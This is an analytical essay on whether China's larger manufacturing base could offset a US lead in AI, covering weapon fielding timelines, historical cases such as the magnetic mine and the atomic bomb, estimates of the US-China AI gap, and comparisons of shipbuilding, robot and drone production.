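# Manufacturing capacity as a counterweight to a rival's lead in AI

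## What would it mean for factories to offset a lead in AI?

Military power rests partly on how good a state's weapons are and partly on how many of them it can build and replace. Artificial intelligence affects quality first, because a state with much better AI could design better missiles, drones, sensors and software, and do so sooner than anyone else. Someone still has to manufacture any weapon that isn't software. Writers on AI and international security therefore disagree over how far a state with weaker AI could compensate with a larger manufacturing economy. They usually have the United States and China in mind, because American companies build the strongest AI models and China makes far more goods.

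The leader is the state with better AI, and so presumably better weapon designs. The rival has weaker AI but more manufacturing capacity. The AI lead is the gap between their AI systems, which analysts usually express as the number of months the rival would need to match the leader's. An industrial base is the factories, workers, suppliers, energy and materials that a state can use to make weapons. Mass means large numbers of weapons, including the ability to replace losses. A twelve-month lead in AI need not produce a twelve-month lead in weapons. The weapons lead could be much longer if AI completes decades of weapons research in a few years, or almost nothing if the better designs cannot be built until factory space is available.

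### From a design to a weapon in use

Suppose the leader in AI wants 6,000 small underwater drones that wait on the seabed and attack passing warships. Its engineers have to design a hull, a motor, a battery, a sonar and guidance software, and AI helps most at this stage. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that AI agents make it practical to try ten thousand solutions to a hard scientific problem, which used to cost too much to consider. Each attempt is cheap enough to be worth making even when its chance of success is only a tiny fraction of a good human team's.

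AI shortens testing less. Simulation can replace some sea trials, and AI can choose the remaining trials and analyze their results quickly. But finding out whether a battery survives six months on the seabed takes six months, unless the engineers have an accelerated test they trust. The factory then needs moulds, machine tools, test benches, contracts for magnets and explosives, and workers who know the job. AI can lay out the plant and write the code for its machines, but the leader must still put up the building and wait for the machines to arrive. Once production starts, the component supplied most slowly limits monthly output.

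Invented figures show how the stages add up, in months:

| Stage | Ordinary schedule | Much better AI | Much better AI and three times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Testing | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Tooling and suppliers | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Building 6,000 drones | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 31 | 23 |

Better AI saves 17 months here, all of them before there is a working design. Getting from a working design to enough weapons in service to affect a war still takes 24 months, and would even if design and testing were instant. Tripling output saves only eight months, but the extra production continues to help every month. If the fleet loses 700 drones a month, a plant that makes 500 a month falls further behind, however advanced the drones are, while one that makes 1,500 can replace the losses.

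The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that losses on that scale are likely between strong opponents, because they now have so much firepower that no system would reliably survive long on the battlefield. A military built around advanced AI would constantly need to replace its key platforms, and the speed of resupply would limit what it could do.

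The third row is the weak point in the table because it assumes that AI does not affect tooling and production, an assumption some analysts reject. The Foundation for American Innovation estimates in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. If AI and robots can also build the factories, fielding time shrinks along with design time, and the side with more manufacturing capacity loses much of its advantage.

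### How much is a lead worth?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a short lead in AI could bring a large military advantage. Superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones. Together they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI would amount to a lead of decades in weapons. Aschenbrenner illustrates the effect of such a lead with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with a technical lead of 20 to 30 years beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. If AI research speeds itself up in a rapid loop, an "intelligence explosion", Aschenbrenner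 thinks even "a lead of mere months could be decisive", since months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones.

Aschenbrenner grants that China could probably outbuild the United States in power supply and in the largest data centres, but he gives two reasons why manufacturing capacity might not offset a lead in AI. First, some early weapons would need little manufacturing, such as hacking that shuts down an opponent's forces, limited drone swarms aimed at its leaders, or engineered pathogens. Second, robot factories would later multiply and produce interceptors by the million and drones by the billion. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly argues that if American models pass the superintelligence threshold while Chinese ones are still approaching it, China's advantage in humanoid robots and drones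 looks much less impressive.

The Gulf War is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it shows what a gap of decades does once the weapons exist. The coalition already had its guided bombs and thermal sights, and Iraq had no industry that could replace its tanks. A leader with brilliant designs but few finished weapons would be in a different position against a rival with a larger industrial base. That objection doesn't apply to hacking, because copying software costs almost nothing. Weisiger doubts that hacking would leave an enemy defenceless. Militaries keep critical systems off outside networks, and cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had strong reasons to try. But those attacks came from human hackers, so they are only weak evidence of what superhuman ones could do.

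In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect superintelligence to matter as much as Aschenbrenner does. They liken a state that alone possessed it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but they also think such a state could be slow to turn its lead into military power. A superintelligence might supply the complete technical plan for a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory nuclear strike, but the speed of construction "may still rely on a nation's preexisting industrial capacity". To show that organisation matters too, they note that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War but Germany, which adopted tanks more systematically, had overtaken it by the Second. The leader's designs would still have value, but it could take years to build the weapon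 that a war-winning plan describes.

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, doubts that a state with advanced AI could always turn it into wealth, power and influence. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. To bring those gains, AGI must do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes the conversion "could prove unworkable". For example, if AI designs a hull for the underwater drone that is twice as hard to detect but needs a scarce alloy and four times the labour, the navy may do better to order more of the old model. CNAS lists productive capacity and new military capabilities among five ways AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China. It calls its method informed speculation, a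 description that also fits most of this literature, including Aschenbrenner's essay.

The parties agree that AI will speed up design, but they differ over whether software or physical weapons will decide a war, how soon AI could run the factories, and how large a lead has to be to be decisive. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that dominance may not come from any single step in AI capability. A state at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A wide lead would also be hard to keep, because rivals can steal a model, train their own on its outputs or sabotage the project. They also take a view of military history from the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, in which military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and better AI adds to it gradually.

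### Conditions for a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. That requires far more than the ability to win a battle or a regional war. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that the first state with sufficiently advanced AI will gain such an advantage the "dominance doctrine". The paper's "replacement doctrine" is the belief that AI will take over much human work without producing any military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others. The dominance doctrine also assumes that the leader keeps control of its own AI, which many researchers doubt.

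*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if three conditions hold. First, military capability must increase extremely fast or discontinuously, because if it rises gradually, other states will build their own systems and stay roughly level. Second, the rival must fail to interfere beforehand, even though it may see the advantage coming and has every reason to attack the project. Third, the new capability must defeat nuclear deterrence, so that the rival can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. The paper grants these conditions for the sake of argument, without claiming that they will hold, to show that a race would then be extremely dangerous.

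The requirement for a sudden leap is harder to meet when an advance depends on factories. A software improvement can arrive overnight, but one that needs two years of plant construction gives the rival time to copy it, counter it or strike, and satellites can photograph the work while it is under way.

The nuclear condition is even harder. Nikita Lalwani, who writes on AI and deterrence with Sam Winter-Levy, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a state has a secure second strike if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. The number of warheads matters less than whether enough would survive, for instance on submarines or mobile launchers. As long as both sides can retaliate this way, striking first would be suicidal.

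Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to break nuclear deterrence. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones would infiltrate and sabotage the launchers, and missile defences would stop any missiles that were left. But this would take millions or billions of drones and thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. That makes it one of the most manufacturing-intensive proposals in the debate, and it depends on robot factories already existing. The Foundation for American Innovation likewise argues that cheap AI-assisted manufacturing could make a disarming strike realistic.

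Others think the obstacle is that the leader couldn't be certain of success. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but not reliable enough to justify the risk. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational policymakers attempting one, since nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and a single warhead that gets through could do intolerable damage. That seems right for any lead short of an extreme one, because the leader would have to risk its own cities on a system it could never fully test.

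Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance," which lets a state subdue its adversaries in conventional war while their nuclear deterrents stay intact, from a "strategic monopoly," which overturns the nuclear balance as well. As long as a rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, even a very large conventional lead can settle only limited matters, such as the fate of an island, a sea lane or an ally. If nuclear-armed submarines keep a rival safe from conquest, that doesn't mean its factories have offset the AI lead, since a much poorer state with the same submarines would be about as safe. Manufacturing capacity therefore has to be judged by how much it helps in conflicts below the nuclear threshold.

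### Matching, denying and winning

A rival could aim for three different outcomes. One is to match the leader by fielding weapons about as good, in at least equal numbers. To get the designs for those weapons, the rival must close the AI lead, steal the leader's results or copy captured equipment before its factories can help.

To deny the leader victory, the rival only has to keep it from getting what it went to war for. The rival can do this with worse weapons if it replaces its losses, spreads out its forces and finds countermeasures, which are equipment or practices that make a weapon less effective without copying it. According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), advantage increasingly goes to the side that can impose unfavourable exchange ratios on its opponent over time, rather than the side with the most advanced platforms. Suppose a $20,000 drone has one chance in twenty of destroying a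 $4 million system. The rival then spends an average of $400,000 on drones for each kill, a tenth of what the leader loses, and a large industrial base can keep that up. This advantage is fragile, because if better AI in the leader's defences cuts the drone's chances to one in four hundred, each kill costs the rival $8 million, twice what the leader loses.

Winning means that the rival gets what it wants against the leader's resistance, and mass alone is less likely to achieve this. Weisiger notes that breakthroughs against a well-prepared defence are exceptionally hard, and that well-supplied defenders who use advanced AI would be even harder to dislodge. The value of mass therefore depends heavily on who is attacking. In a war over Taiwan, China's factories would be supplying the side with the harder task, because China would have to cross a strait, land an army and keep it supplied, while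 the United States and Taiwan would only have to stop it. If the United States were instead trying to force its will on China near the Chinese coast, China would only have to stop the United States from getting what it wants.

Which of these results is possible depends on several factors. One is how long the leader takes to field a weapon in useful numbers, compared with how long the rival takes to notice it, devise an answer and produce that answer. The length of the war matters because a short war is fought with existing stocks, and extra factories help only if the fighting lasts until their output arrives. The rival's plants must also keep running under attack and without imports from the leader's side. Finally, the number of better weapons that one good design can defeat or replace determines how many extra weapons the rival needs.

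The size of the AI lead will change over time. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, simulated two competing economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some runs, the spread of technology eroded the early lead. In others, the leader's gains funded more hardware and wider use of AI, and a modest lead compounded until the follower could no longer challenge it. The model is economic and does not simulate combat, but its result on timing is relevant to a state that relies on its factories. The follower gained far more by acting while the gap was small than by trying to stop the leader later.

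## How long does a new weapon's advantage last?

A new weapon gives the leader an advantage from when the leader has enough units in service until the rival has enough copies or countermeasures. Because the leader also needs time to manufacture the weapon, the rival can sometimes finish first, even with worse AI and a later start.

### Calculating the window

Start the clock when the leader has a working design, and count in months. The leader has enough weapons in service at month F. The rival notices the weapon at month O, takes D months to devise an answer and P months to produce it in quantity. Its answer therefore arrives at month O + D + P, and the leader's advantage lasts for the difference:

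window = O + D + P − F

If the result is zero or less, the rival's response is ready by the time the weapon is, so the leader has no period of advantage.

In an invented example using the seabed drones, the leader needs 24 months to get from a working design to a useful fleet. The rival needs four months to devise a decoy that triggers the drones and six months to build enough decoys. If sea trials or spies reveal the drones at month 12, the decoys arrive at month 22, two months before the fleet is ready. If the leader keeps the drones secret until it first uses them at month 24, the decoys arrive at month 34, which gives the leader a ten-month advantage. The leader gains an advantage only if the drones stay secret past month 14, and each month of secrecy after that adds one month to it.

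AI could change any of these numbers, for either side:

| Case | F | O | D | P | Answer arrives | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal the weapon | 24 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 22 | none |
| Secret until first use | 24 | 24 | 4 | 6 | 34 | 10 |
| Leader fields twice as fast, tests reveal the weapon | 12 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| Leader fields twice as fast, secret until first use | 12 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 22 | 10 |
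| Rival devises its answer twice as fast, secret until first use | 24 | 24 | 2 | 6 | 32 | 8 |
| Rival produces its answer twice as fast, secret until first use | 24 | 24 | 4 | 3 | 31 | 7 |

If the weapon stays secret until first use, O equals F, so the two cancel and the window is D + P. Faster fielding then starts the leader's ten months sooner but doesn't lengthen them. It does help a leader that can't keep the secret, because it gives the rival less warning.

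AI could make the rival discover a new weapon earlier or later. The leader could replace some sea trials with simulations, which would leave less for satellites to photograph. The rival could use AI to search satellite images, shipping records and job advertisements for signs of a new production line. It isn't clear which side would gain more.

The leader can also gain a new advantage after losing the old one. Suppose it writes guidance software that ignores the decoys and installs it across the fleet in a month. If the rival needs ten months to develop each countermeasure and the leader issues an effective update every eight months, the rival never catches up. Better AI helps most here, since a software update doesn't need a factory. But the rival may be able to respond with software too, and both armies in Ukraine have gone through many such cycles.

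In the formula, each side's equipment arrives all at once. In practice, the first thousand decoys would protect some ships well before the last thousand arrived. A window also does not guarantee a result. If the leader needs an 18-month blockade to force terms on the rival, ten months of superiority may not be enough.

### Copying a weapon and countering it

How long the rival needs depends heavily on whether it tries to copy the weapon or counter it. Copying the seabed drone requires a quiet motor, a battery that lasts six months underwater, a good sonar and software that can tell a destroyer from a ferry. Countering it might require only an unmanned barge that sounds like a destroyer. The barge protects the rival's ships but doesn't threaten the leader's, so a countermeasure is better at keeping the leader from winning than at helping the rival win. Some weapons also have no cheap countermeasure.

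The best-known argument that copying weapons has become slow is *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, a winter 2018–19 article by the political scientists Gilli and Gilli. They argue that weapons have become exponentially more complex and that imitation no longer saves time or money. They dispute the "advantage of backwardness", the idea that a state that is behind can catch up cheaply by using other countries' research.

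Gilli and Gilli contrast battleships with fighter jets. Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906, making older battleships obsolete. Germany had a comparable ship in service less than three years later, by October 1909. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. China's J-20 followed about twelve years later, in 2017, and Gilli and Gilli considered Chinese fighters still inferior to American ones.

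A copy of a weapon that is almost right may be useless. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) points out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, and it identifies engines and aerospace software as areas where China lagged. Stolen blueprints don't solve this, because much of the knowledge is tacit, learned by engineers and machinists from experience and never written down. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

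Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied to the Gillis' article, and *International Security* published their reply and the Gillis' response together as Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), *Correspondence*. Other writers consider imitation more effective. An article on China-US Focus argues that imitation lets China produce new hardware faster and in larger quantities than the United States, though it adds that a state can waste the opportunity that backwardness offers. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, 2014 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, said that Chinese weapons had improved mainly because better factories could now use foreign components and technology, some of it stolen.

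Gilli and Gilli are probably right about stealth fighters and submarines, which are among the hardest machines to copy. Even for these, their evidence is dated, since China now builds J-20s with its own engines. Their argument applies much less to a cheap drone made largely from commercial parts. Complexity also slows the leader. A weapon that takes the rival twelve years to copy will probably take the leader many years to field, and the rival can use those years to develop a countermeasure.

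### The magnetic mine and the atomic bomb

Germany began laying magnetic mines off the British coast in September 1939. The mines lay on the seabed and exploded when they detected the disturbance that a ship's steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. British minesweepers worked by cutting the mooring cables of floating mines, so they could not clear magnetic ones. Mines of all types sank roughly 120,000 tons of merchant shipping in November.

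On the night of 22 November 1939, a German aircraft dropped a magnetic mine on mudflats near Shoeburyness, in the Thames Estuary. Lieutenant-Commander John Ouvry took it apart the next day, and the Royal Navy learned exactly how it worked. By the spring, the navy's minesweepers were towing electrified cables that set the mines off at a safe distance, and it was "degaussing" ships, or reducing their magnetism with electric coils. Shipping losses to mines in April 1940 were about a sixth of November's.

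Germany already had the magnetic mine in service, so its advantage runs from first use. Britain took about two and a half months to identify the mechanism and roughly four more to devise and produce a countermeasure, which gave Germany an advantage of six or seven months. Britain had a head start because it had laid magnetic mines itself in 1918, and the countermeasure needed cable and generators rather than new factories. Germany also had only a small stock of the mines when it began using them, so it lost the element of surprise before it could do the most damage.

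Germany waited longer, until after the Normandy landings in June 1944, to use a later mine that reacted to the change in water pressure under a passing ship. The Allies never found a reliable way to sweep this mine during the war and had to slow their ships down instead. The advantage lasted until Germany surrendered, but it was not decisive.

The atomic bomb had no countermeasure, so the Soviet Union had to copy it. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and used one three weeks later. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, about 49 months after the American test. Most of that time went into finding uranium and building the reactors and chemical plants that turned it into plutonium. Secrecy doesn't explain the delay, because Soviet agents had been reporting on the project since 1941, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave them a description of the plutonium bomb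 before the American test. The first Soviet bomb closely copied that design.

A country needs more than a first test to have enough weapons to affect a war. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. The Soviet Union reached about 50 around 1952, so the American lead measured by stockpile was also about four years. Yet the American monopoly didn't prevent the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948.

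Two cases are too few to establish how long an advantage typically lasts, but they suggest when a larger industrial base would help. Britain needed an intact mine to study more than it needed factories. The Soviet Union had the design but lacked the plants, so more industrial capacity would have shortened its delay considerably.

### The AI gap in months

The window formula starts from a working design, and the AI lead affects how much earlier the leader gets one. Suppose the rival never learns of the weapon, but its own AI can produce the same design L months after the leader's did. If the rival then needs R months to field the weapon and the leader needs F, the leader's window is L + R − F. With an AI lead of nine months and 24 months of fielding time on each side, the window is nine months. Each month that the rival's industrial base cuts from its fielding time offsets one month of the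 AI lead, so the window shrinks to three months if the rival can field the weapon in 18 months and disappears if it can do so in 15.

This calculation favors the rival because it assumes that the rival chooses to build the same weapon and that equally good AI produces equally good designs in the same time. The lead in this calculation should be the time China will take to match today's best American model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), calls this the forward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago American models were as good as China's best model is today.

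scaling01 estimated a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. But the trend for Chinese models implied that they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April, only after about 11 months. A projection based on the two fastest-improving Chinese developers gave just under nine months.

Most other estimates measure past gaps. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while the tests DeepSeek selected had suggested two. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as good overall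 as an American one from the previous December, a gap of six months. The gap in hacking was four months. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months.

A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. On the scale CAISI used, GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in its comparison, had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it more than 90 percent of the time.

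Comparisons of test scores vary even more. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported in April that Stanford's annual AI Index had found a gap of only 2.7 percent. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, the best Chinese model was four points behind in January and 18 behind on 8 December, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The gap grew partly because a new version of the index gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks. But the best American model had also gained seven points in little more than a month, compared with one point for the best Chinese model.

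Averages also hide weaknesses that matter in war. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI gave models 41 software flaws to exploit. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the leading American models achieved it for 20 flaws on average. None of these evaluations measured weapons design. For the end of 2026, six to nine months seems a reasonable estimate of the backward-looking gap, and the forward-looking gap is probably closer to a year.

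### How the AI gap could close or widen

Copying an AI model can be much easier than copying a jet engine. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a stolen copy works immediately on suitable chips, without the unwritten know-how that machinists need to build an engine. A successful theft could close the gap in models overnight. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model at scale, and scaling01 notes that the number and speed of those chips would matter in an all-out war.

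Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to use. Epoch AI found that during the first months of 2026 the best of these "open-weight" models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported the same figure, from Mozilla, for Chinese models. Publication lets any army run a fairly recent model on its own computers, where no foreign supplier can switch it off. It does little to give China American capabilities, since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes China's open models as reinforcing its industrial dominance.

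China gains more directly from distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found that the practice had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. Beijing encourages it as a way to get cheap AI into factories. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms and data had also contributed.

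tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese AI capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The division matters in a war, because the leader would presumably cut off whatever access it could. The rival would keep the models it had already trained, but it might improve them more slowly.

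American restrictions are already having some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that safeguards against distillation had helped delay the next flagship model from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. Chinese developers have little computing power to spare. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic alone had spent over ten times as much on computing in the previous year as two leading Chinese developers combined. American officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, although DeepSeek optimised the finished model to run on Huawei chips.

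A lead in AI helps an army only once the army uses the model. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead, but its armed forces take 18 months to approve and install a new model, while the rival's take six. The rival's forces would then have an equivalent model 14 months after the leader developed it, four months before the leader's own forces. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* makes a similar argument about national strategy. It describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through society, though many national security officials see it as a sprint to invent it first. The delay may be shorter for weapons design, since a few hundred engineers can adopt a new model much faster than an entire army can.

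### Preparing to ride out a lead

A state that fears falling behind in AI could try to sabotage a rival's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence based on that threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war.

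A state can instead prepare for weapons it can't prevent. In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this approach to the United States. They worry about an all-out race in which each state believes that the first to reach artificial general intelligence will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy is inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. The aim is to deter war and avoid disaster whoever is ahead, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

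Frelinger and Mueller write about a state that currently leads, but the same preparations would suit a rival that is behind. The rival would work on shortening its response time before it knew what weapon it would face. Better surveillance would help it discover the weapon sooner. Engineers with their own test ranges could start work on a captured weapon the day it arrived, and stocks of motors, explosives and chips would let factories begin production without waiting for suppliers. If those preparations halved both D and P in the invented example, a weapon that stayed secret until first use would give the leader a five-month advantage instead of a ten-month one. The rival would also need enough dispersed forces and spare equipment to survive those five months.

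This kind of preparation is hard to plan, because a state can't stockpile responses to a weapon nobody has thought of. It works best if many different responses need the same things, such as batteries, small motors, radios, machine tools and people who can reorganise a production line quickly. It would work badly against something like the atomic bomb, which had no countermeasure and required a new industry to copy. It also costs money every year, whether or not the threat appears, though it would cost much less for a state whose civilian factories already make most of the necessary parts.

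## How much larger is China's manufacturing base?

By common measures, China's total manufacturing output is less than twice that of the United States, while its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. The first figure includes food and medicines, and the second covers shipyards that mostly build tankers and container ships. The most useful comparison would be how many missiles, fuses or drone motors each country could make per month after a year of war, but nobody publishes it.

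### Factories, machines and power

Economists usually compare manufacturing by value added, which is what factories earn from their products minus what they spend on materials and parts. bne IntelliNews' *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* cites World Bank figures running to 2025 that put China at 28 percent of the world total, the United States at 17 percent, the eurozone at 15 percent and Japan at 5 percent. China's output is therefore about 1.6 times America's. Opportimes' *China leads global value-added manufacturing* (2025) put China's share at 27 percent in 2024, up from 9 percent in 2004. Chinese officials tend to cite about 30 percent, which China Daily (2025) attributes to the industry ministry and describes as a share of industrial output.

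According to the economist Richard Baldwin's *Is China Still the World's Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?*, that share climbed very rapidly from 1995 to 2015, grew more slowly afterwards and recently slipped by almost a percentage point. American manufacturing has had a small upturn since the pandemic, its first noticeable one in a decade or two.

Value added in dollars probably understates how many more goods China makes than the United States. The quantity matters to an army that loses drones every day. Suppose a Chinese factory earns $100 of value added on a drone, and an American factory earns $400 on one that does the same job. If China makes four times as many drones, the two countries record the same value added.

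The gap is much wider in new factory equipment. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025. That was 59 percent of the world total and about nine times the almost 38,500 installed in American factories. In China, electronics makers bought the most, with 96,400, followed by car makers with 78,900, up 38 percent in a year, and the metal and machinery industry with 78,700, up 44 percent (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*). Those three industries would matter most in a switch to making drones, vehicles and munitions.

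China has about two million robots at work, roughly 4.5 times as many as second-placed Japan, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). But China also has far more factory workers. The Robot Report puts the number of robots per 10,000 workers at 1,220 in South Korea, 449 in Germany, 446 in Japan and only 166 in China, which ranks behind the United States. Chinese industry still depends heavily on labour. That could be an advantage when a plant has to change products quickly, because people can often learn a new assembly job sooner than engineers can rebuild a robot cell.

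China's lead is smaller in machine tools, the lathes, mills and grinders that cut metal parts. China makes roughly a third of the world's supply by value, but Japanese, German and Swiss companies still make many of the most precise ones. China also makes more than a billion smartphones a year, although it is short of the most advanced chips.

Factories also need electricity. RUSI, a London defence think tank, reports that China added about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated capacity. Even so, a new factory is much less likely to have to wait for a power connection in China than in the United States.

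### Where the figure of 232 comes from

The most widely repeated comparison comes from a single US Office of Naval Intelligence briefing slide, which began circulating online in July 2023. The Navy confirmed to the website The War Zone that the slide was authentic. Trevithick (2023) reported in *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China’s 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* that the slide put the capacity of China's shipyards at about 23.25 million gross tons and that of American yards at less than 100,000, a ratio of about 232 to 1.

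Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, and shipping companies use it for merchant vessels. Navies measure warships by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. One large container ship can exceed 200,000 gross tons, more than twice the American total on the slide. Because that total is so small, the ratio would fall from 232 to about 116 if American yards completed one more ship of 100,000 gross tons each year, but the naval balance would barely change.

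A Navy spokesperson told Trevithick that the Office of Naval Intelligence had compiled the slide from public sources to show context and trends, and had not intended it as a thorough study of Chinese commercial shipbuilding. Trevithick adds that it is unclear how much American commercial capacity the slide counts. The slide also puts naval work at over 70 percent of Chinese shipbuilding revenue. That share would be surprising for the world's largest builder of merchant ships, and Trevithick couldn't establish how the analysts had calculated it.

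The same slide has a more useful forecast for warships. It puts China's fleet at 355 "battle force" ships in 2020 and 475 in 2035, and the American fleet at 296 in 2020 and 305 to 317 in 2035. A battle force includes combat ships, submarines, mine warfare vessels, large amphibious ships and large support ships. China's fleet would grow by 120 ships and America's by 9 to 21, leaving China's about one and a half times as large. That is a serious lead, but far smaller than 232 to one. Ship counts are also imperfect because a 1,500-ton corvette counts the same as an aircraft carrier, and American warships are larger on average. China also moved 22 corvettes to its coast guard in 2021, which lowered its navy's ship count even though the ships stayed in Chinese service.

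China's fleet is also newer. *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that China had launched about 70 percent of its warships after 2010, compared with about 25 percent for the US Navy. It also cites a naval intelligence assessment that China has dozens of commercial shipyards larger and more productive than the largest American ones.

In a war, China's commercial yards could build hulls for transports, tankers and simple warships, though a destroyer also needs radars, missile launchers and turbines that merchant yards don't make. Trevithick notes that the US Navy's *Lewis B. Puller* class of floating bases uses a design derived from an oil tanker. Repair may be even more important. According to the naval intelligence briefing, more than 50 Chinese dry docks are physically large enough for an aircraft carrier, and a destroyer with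 a damaged hull needs a dock and welders first. American repair yards already struggled in peacetime. In November 2022, 18 of the Navy's 50 attack submarines (36 percent) were in maintenance or waiting for it, against a target of no more than 20 percent. China's merchant yards would therefore help its navy a good deal in a long war, but much less in the first weeks.

### Half a million drones a month or a billion a year

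Estimates of how many drones China could make differ even more than the shipbuilding figures. Kommersant's *Bloomberg* (2026) reports an October estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence that China could quickly raise production to 500,000 drones a month, or six million a year. In July 2025, Feldmann and Keselman argued in *Factories First* that Chinese civilian manufacturers could retool in under a year and then make a billion armed drones annually, about 167 times the Bloomberg figure.

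Much of the difference arises because the estimates measure different things. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated what China could reach quickly. Feldmann and Keselman estimated what its civilian industry could do after up to a year of retooling, and they calculated that a billion drones would take less than 1 percent of existing capacity and leave the rest of the economy unharmed.

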